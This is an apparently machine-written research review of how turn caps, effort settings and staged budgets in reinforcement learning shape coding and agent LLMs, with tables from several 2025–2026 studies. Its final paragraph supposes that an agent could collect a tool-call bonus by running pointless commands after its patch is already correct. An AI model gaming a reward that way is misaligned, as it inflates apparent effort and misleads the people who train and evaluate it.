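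The smaller differences in the table may be noise, since most of these figures come from one training run per setting. When Lamb and colleagues repeated training for two of the rewards with new random seeds, results at a given budget varied by a few points for Sigmoid-Gate and by around ten for the other, so the order of Dual, Gate and Sigmoid-Gate is uncertain. The gap between Gate and Trunc is larger and appears in all three measures, but more runs would be needed to confirm it.

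Most coding systems stop episodes at the cap, as Trunc does, because extra turns use more compute. A compromise would be to tell the agent it has 60 turns, stop it at 100 and give no reward for anything submitted after turn 60. Training would then still include some overruns, but no episode would run past turn 100. The trained agent would still need a hard cut-off, because none of the ten rewards made agents stay within the budget every time.

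Without further training, the models trained with turn budgets also adjusted to the stated budget on AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps and on ASTRA, a separate benchmark of personal-assistant tasks with budgets as low as 2 turns. But Lamb and colleagues gave the agent the same Python interface and batching advice on ASTRA, so this is transfer to new tasks more than to a new way of working.

### Effort levels in Kimi K3

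Some developers let users choose a level of effort instead of a number of turns. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report on Moonshot AI's open model, describes reinforcement learning at several levels of reasoning effort, including on coding and agent tasks. According to the launch announcement, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), the model would run at maximum effort by default, and low and high settings would be added later.

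Lamb and colleagues, who credit Gate-Neg to Kimi K3, describe this training second-hand. They report that Moonshot AI trained a separate expert model for each effort level, using a step-function reward that dropped all at once when an episode went past a limit. Moonshot AI then trained a single model to imitate all of the experts.

A step function gives every success within the limit the same reward, so an agent has no reason to rush once it is sure of finishing in time. An earlier Moonshot AI agent, the web-search agent described in *Kimi Researcher*, always had an incentive to be quick. Its training discounted the reward for correct episodes, so its first steps earned more in a short success than in a long one.

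An expert trained for one effort level can learn a single pace and doesn't need to track how many turns it has left. The combined model has to match its pace to the setting the user chose. This training could make episodes shorter or longer on request without teaching the agent to change its plan as its turns run out.

Effort settings can still change what agents attempt. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on improving AI training methods. At the lowest effort setting, only 8% of submissions changed the learning algorithm, while the rest adjusted things like logging and optimisation settings. At the highest setting, 64% changed the algorithm, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. So agents working at low effort avoid more ambitious work, rather than just doing less of the same work. However, these agents weren't responding to a turn cap, and an agent that reasons less may also fail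 to see the harder options.

### Exploration, setup and repository repair

Agents can learn to use fewer turns under a small budget and to do more in each turn. These experiments give much less evidence that agents learn to weigh exploration or setup against the number of turns they have left.

In AppWorld, exploration mostly means reading API documentation and looking through the user's data. The prompt tells the agent to do this first, whatever its budget, and to look up every API before calling it. An agent with 10 turns might read less documentation than one with 32, or it might read the same amount in fewer turns. Lamb and colleagues report how many calls the agents made per turn but not what the calls were for.

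Saving turns limits exploration more directly in BabyAI, because the agent gets a new view only at the end of a turn. If it sends seven moves at once, it misses six chances to look around. The agent in the episode with the seven-move turn did this under a tight budget, but that is a single example. Neither environment requires setup, since everything the agent needs already works when the episode starts.

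An agent with a shell can batch repository setup by installing packages and running the tests in one command, at the risk that an early failure makes the rest of the output useless. If batching cut the setup in the earlier example from 12 turns to 6, setup would be worthwhile with 19 turns left instead of 25. An agent that had learned to batch under a tight cap might then build a test environment in cases where an agent that doesn't batch should skip it.

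Song and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from repository repair itself. They evaluated SWE-Master with caps from 25 to 150 turns. As the cap rose, it solved more tasks, with little further gain beyond 125, and used more turns on average. An agent that ignored the cap would show the same pattern, because a higher cap cuts off fewer of its long attempts. For example, if its attempts needed 20, 60 or 130 turns equally often, it would average 23 turns under a cap of 25 and 70 under a cap of 150.

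The harness in Tang and colleagues' experiments also reminded the agent to save turns for checking and submission, but the agent still tested less as training went on. Every episode had a cap of 60 turns, so the experiments can't show whether the agent would have planned differently with more turns.

Researchers could separate the effects of planning from those of cut-offs by varying the stated budget while keeping the real limit high, as Lamb and colleagues did. SWE-Master's harness already prints the maximum on every turn. It could print 40 in half of the episodes and 150 in the other half, with the real limit at 150 in all of them. If the agent planned around its turns, it would read fewer files before its first edit and build a test environment less often in the episodes that showed 40, and these differences would appear well before turn 40.

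## Training under one cap and working under another

Developers often let a coding agent work longer in evaluation than in training. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, every agent had up to 60 turns and 65,536 tokens of context in training, and up to 150 turns and 131,072 tokens on the benchmarks. An agent that has learned to finish within 60 turns may make little use of the extra 90.

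### Why the training cap is shorter

Training uses a lower cap mainly to save compute, because it runs many more episodes than an evaluation, which needs only one attempt per task. Tang and colleagues' plain GRPO run produced 16,928 episodes, which could take up to about 1.0 million turns under a cap of 60, or 2.5 million under a cap of 150. One pass through their 1,442 benchmark tasks takes at most about 216,000 turns even at the higher cap, and they wanted the agent to have room during evaluation to read, check its work and submit.

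Token limits can also differ between training and evaluation. In one experiment, *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model with a limit of 8K tokens and evaluates it with a limit of 16K.

A short cap saves compute but restricts what the agent can practise. In the plain GRPO run, all eight attempts failed in 50.9% of groups, so the model learned nothing from those groups. Many of the tasks were probably too hard for a 9-billion-parameter model, but a repair that needs 80 turns would fail on every attempt under a cap of 60, however good the agent was. Tang and colleagues don't report how many of these failures came from hitting the cap. They also evaluated every model at 150 turns and none at 60, so their scores don't show how much the extra turns helped.

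### Longer tasks make training unstable

Tang and colleagues' other reason is stability, for which they cite *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026). Long tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so Kim, Cho and colleagues isolated the effect of length by building sets of tasks with the same rules and kind of reasoning that differed only in how many actions a solution takes. Their experiments covered Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Length alone was enough to cause severe instability, which they attributed to exploration and credit assignment.

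To see the exploration problem, suppose an agent chooses the right action 90% of the time and a single mistake ruins the attempt.

| Actions needed | Chance of success | Groups of eight with both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 98% |
| 20 | 12% | 65% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 1.4% |

At 60 actions, every attempt fails in nearly every group, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. *h1* (2025) proves a similar result for chains of reasoning steps. With a reward only at the end, the batch size needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and training on short chains first removes most of the problem. Mistakes do less harm in coding than in this model, since a bad search usually wastes a turn rather than the whole episode.

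Credit assignment gets harder as episodes get longer because GRPO multiplies a single advantage by a sum with one term per action. In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the variance of the resulting gradient estimate grows in proportion to the number of turns if the terms are roughly uncorrelated and no single action decides the result. A 60-turn episode then gives an estimate with four times the variance of a 15-turn one, so training needs four times as many episodes to reduce the variance to the same level.

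They compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to the model's weights, moves towards the versions that score well, and involves no sum over turns. On Sudoku boards with 5 or 10 empty cells, where each turn could fill one cell, the two methods were competitive. With 15 empty cells, evolution strategies beat the best GRPO run by 12.5 percentage points. That fits the theory, although the difference is four puzzles out of 32.

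All of these results concern the number of actions a task needs, which a turn cap doesn't change. A Sudoku that needs 15 turns is impossible under a 10-turn cap. Kim, Cho and colleagues shortened their tasks by letting the agent bundle several steps into one action, or by splitting the goal into subgoals, and both made training more stable. The equivalent for a coding agent is a better tool, such as an edit tool that does in one call what took three attempts in the shell. Their paper is therefore weaker support for a 60-turn cap than it first appears. A low cap can still help by ending failed attempts sooner, but only on tasks that the agent can finish within the cap.

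### Whether skills carry over to longer tasks

Kim, Cho and colleagues also found that models trained on the shortened tasks did better on longer versions, with no further training. They call this horizon generalisation. The result is encouraging for anyone who trains with 60 turns and deploys with 150, but they built their tasks so that later steps follow the same rules as earlier ones. In a long repair, by contrast, the agent may be undoing an edit from turn 30 by turn 100, or working out why its second theory of the bug was wrong, and short episodes give it little practice at either.

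Carry-over was much weaker in other experiments. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned by imitation to complete four-step tasks perfectly, but it completed 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the sixteen-step tasks.

The per-step figures help explain why. When the model was given a correct history and had only to choose the next action, its accuracy after the fourth step was 68.8% on the eight-step tasks. At that rate, it would get all four remaining steps right about 22% of the time, close to the 25% observed. On the sixteen-step tasks its accuracy was 50.4%, and at that rate it would almost never get all twelve remaining steps right. A model that had only learned to stop after four steps would have chosen the wrong action nearly every time after that, so most of the failure came from a lack of skill. Models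 trained directly on the longer tasks did learn them. But those tasks also involved more and larger files, so length may not be the only cause.

*From Player to Master* (2026) used GRPO to train a model that keeps notes on a game and gives advice for the next round. It compared training episodes of 2 turns with episodes of 5. The model trained on 5-turn episodes did better over many rounds, with a gap that appeared only after the first few games and then widened. Two-turn episodes give little practice in the skill involved, which is keeping a hypothesis and revising it when later evidence contradicts it.

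A short training cap does the least harm when late turns need the same skills as early ones. Submitting a patch is the same action on turn 140 as on turn 40, but an agent probably can't learn to recover from a wrong diagnosis if its training episodes end soon after the first patch.

### Raising the cap in stages

Some developers start with a low cap and raise it as the agent improves, which should give the agent a usable signal early in training and practice with long episodes later. For example, in a two-stage run from August 2025, Golubev and colleagues doubled both the 40-turn cap and the context length once the score had begun to level off. The table gives the share of tasks solved on a single attempt, with standard errors, and the share solved at least once in ten attempts.

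| Benchmark | One attempt, stage 1 | One attempt, stage 2 | Ten attempts, stage 1 | Ten attempts, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 35.7% ± 0.3 | 39.0% ± 0.5 | 54.6% | 58.4% |
| SWE-rebench, May | 36.5% ± 1.6 | 35.0% ± 1.5 | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| SWE-rebench, June | 31.2% ± 0.8 | 31.7% ± 1.3 | 53.7% | 53.7% |

The gain on SWE-bench Verified doesn't appear on either set of SWE-rebench tasks. Part of it may come from a larger context window rather than from training, because Golubev and colleagues evaluated the stage 1 model with 65K tokens of context and the stage 2 model with 131K. Evaluating the stage 1 model with 131K as well would have shown how much the larger window contributed by itself.

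Their choice of tasks may also have reduced the benefit of the longer cap. Before the second stage, they removed tasks that the agent already solved often, and also every task it had never solved, because those were probably unsolvable. This left 2,028 of 7,249 tasks. But the agent had made those attempts under a cap of 40 turns, so the filter would have removed any repair that needed 60, even though the second stage allowed enough turns to attempt it.

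*AgentGym-RL* (2025) describes a more general version, in which the cap rises through a fixed sequence h₁ < h₂ < … < hₙ, with one value for each phase of training. The schedule was motivated by preliminary runs that allowed many turns from the start, in which the agent often drifted into redundant reasoning and unproductive actions until training collapsed. These runs are evidence for starting with a low cap, but they don't show that raising it later works better than keeping it low.

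Tai and colleagues give a similar reason for raising their search agent's cap to 75 turns gradually. With a large cap from the start, early episodes often ended in a long series of poor actions after the agent had lost track of the task, and training on those actions taught it little. They compare this with a run fixed at 75 turns, which showed little early benefit on validation questions. That run used a different method, on-policy distillation, which trains a model to match a stronger model's predictions. They also report only the early benefit, so a fixed cap might have caught up later.

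*KLong* (2026) applies the idea to clock time, lengthening the time limit over successive stages of reinforcement learning. The resulting agent beat strong baselines on extremely long tasks, but it had first been trained on long transcripts split into pieces, and the final result doesn't show how much each method contributed.

The closest available comparison to a controlled one is from supervised training. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate transcripts of a stronger model working in a shell. Training on the first 16K tokens of each transcript from the outset led to 110 successful attempts on Terminal-Bench. Training on shorter openings first, and then on the continuations to which the resulting model assigned the highest probability, led to 126. Using only half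 of the long transcripts led to 122 and took 23% less training time.

This supports moving from short episodes to long ones. But the second stage also selects which continuations to use, so some of the gain may come from the selection. In reinforcement learning, unlike in imitation learning, an agent that fails every long episode has no successful ones to learn from.

### What extra turns buy after training

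SWE-Master provides the most useful curve for a coding agent, covering caps from 25 to 150 turns and levelling off beyond 125. DeepSWE varies tokens instead of turns, and its curve flattens earlier, rising by at most 2 percentage points beyond 32K tokens.

SWE-Master also trained with 150 turns, so its curve shows only what an agent loses when the cap is tighter than in training. Nobody seems to have published a curve showing how a coding agent performs as the cap rises from its training value to well above it.

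For an agent that takes no notice of the cap, the whole curve follows from a single run. Its resolve rate at cap T is

share of attempts that finish with a correct patch in T turns or fewer

so a run at 150 turns predicts the result at 50. If the agent does better than that under a real cap of 50, it has adapted to the limit. The curve flattens where few successes take any longer.

SWE-Master is a partial exception. Its trained agent had nearly the same resolve rate with a cap of 125 turns as with 150. Under the higher cap, its episodes clustered between 120 and 140 turns, so the lower cap should have cut off many of them. The step counter may have led the agent to finish sooner under the lower cap, or the evaluation may have graded the files as they stood at the cut-off, when many patches were already right. Under either explanation, the last 25 turns did little to improve the patches.

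Training can also change how many of the available turns an agent uses. The 30-billion-parameter research agent in *MiroThinker* (2025) ran much longer episodes after reinforcement learning than before it, and its accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 8 to 10 points on average. *MiroThinker* attributes the gain to the additional interaction, but training could equally have made the agent better at searching, which also lengthened its episodes. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the trained model with its turn allowance cut to what the earlier version used.

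### Lacking the skill or stopping out of habit

Suppose an agent trained with a cap of 60 turns submits a wrong patch on turn 50 of an evaluation that allows 150. It may have been unable to improve the patch, in which case the remaining 100 turns would not have helped. Or it may have been able to improve it but stopped because training had rewarded stopping by turn 60.

Training under a constant cap could plausibly teach an agent to submit by a certain turn, even if the cap is later raised. If no training episode goes past turn 60, every rewarded submission comes by then, and the agent gets no practice at acting on turn 61. An agent that counts its turns but doesn't see the limit can't tell that the limit has changed. Showing the number of turns left should help, particularly if the agent has trained with a range of stated budgets. A reminder fixed to one turn could make the habit worse.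 An instruction to wrap up on turn 50 is good advice under a cap of 60 but comes 90 turns too early under a cap of 150.

One way to tell whether an agent stopped out of habit or lacked the skill to find its own mistakes is to reject its submission and make it continue. If it then fixes the patch, it had stopped out of habit. Mohsin and colleagues' audits of submitted patches were close to this test, and most of them changed nothing. That agent seems to have lacked the skill, and a looser cap wouldn't have helped.

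Dang and colleagues argue that the length of training examples affects when an agent gives up. They trained the same model on the same transcripts, cut at four lengths, and counted successful attempts under identical evaluation conditions. They also noted whether the agent ran into the main failure and recovered, or avoided it.

| Transcript kept for training | Successful attempts | Recovered from the failure | Avoided the failure | Training time |
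|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens | 78 | 61 | 17 | 10 hours |
| 8K tokens | 97 | 72 | 25 | 22 hours |
| 12K tokens | 111 | 82 | 29 | 35 hours |
| 16K tokens | 110 | 83 | 27 | 51 hours |

According to Dang and colleagues, the model trained with a 4K-token limit tended to stop too early, while the one trained with a 16K limit tended to go on too long. The 16K model had no more successful attempts than the 12K model, and its successful attempts averaged 12.7 turns, compared with 10.8 for the 12K model.

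The early stopping could be habit or lack of skill, because cutting transcripts could cause either. Cutting removes the later turns, where the stronger model recovers from its errors, so the model may not learn what to do when work takes longer. It also removes the endings of long transcripts, so the model sees only short ones finish and may learn that work ends quickly. The table shows improvement in avoiding failures as well as in recovering from them, which suggests that the model lacked more than persistence.

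Tang and colleagues report a clearer case of missing skill in reinforcement learning. In one run, they gave the agent hints that named the file and function to change and described the edit. Episodes shortened from 52 turns to 34, and many more attempts succeeded. At evaluation, without the hints and with 150 turns available, the agent averaged 32.7% across three benchmarks, below plain GRPO's 35.3%. It had seldom needed to find the faulty code itself, and more turns didn't make up for the lost practice. In another version, the hints explained only the kind of repair, so the agent still had to search for the code. Episodes also shortened, to 48 turns, but this version scored 38.3%. The practice that a short episode leaves out therefore seems to matter more than the episode's length.

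Under a looser cap, an agent can also waste more turns on bad habits that the old cap cut short. A loop that begins on turn 50 wastes 10 turns under a cap of 60 and 100 turns under a cap of 150. Golubev and colleagues observed that their longest episodes often came from an agent stuck in a loop, and they warn that masking these episodes removes the examples from which the agent would learn to break out.

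*LexiHorizon* (2026) tries to encourage longer exploration in search agents directly. It gives a small bonus for tool calls, up to a limit, but only in episodes whose answer earns some reward. An agent therefore can't collect the bonus by searching aimlessly and failing, but a coding agent trained this way could still collect it by running a few pointless commands after its patch was already correct.
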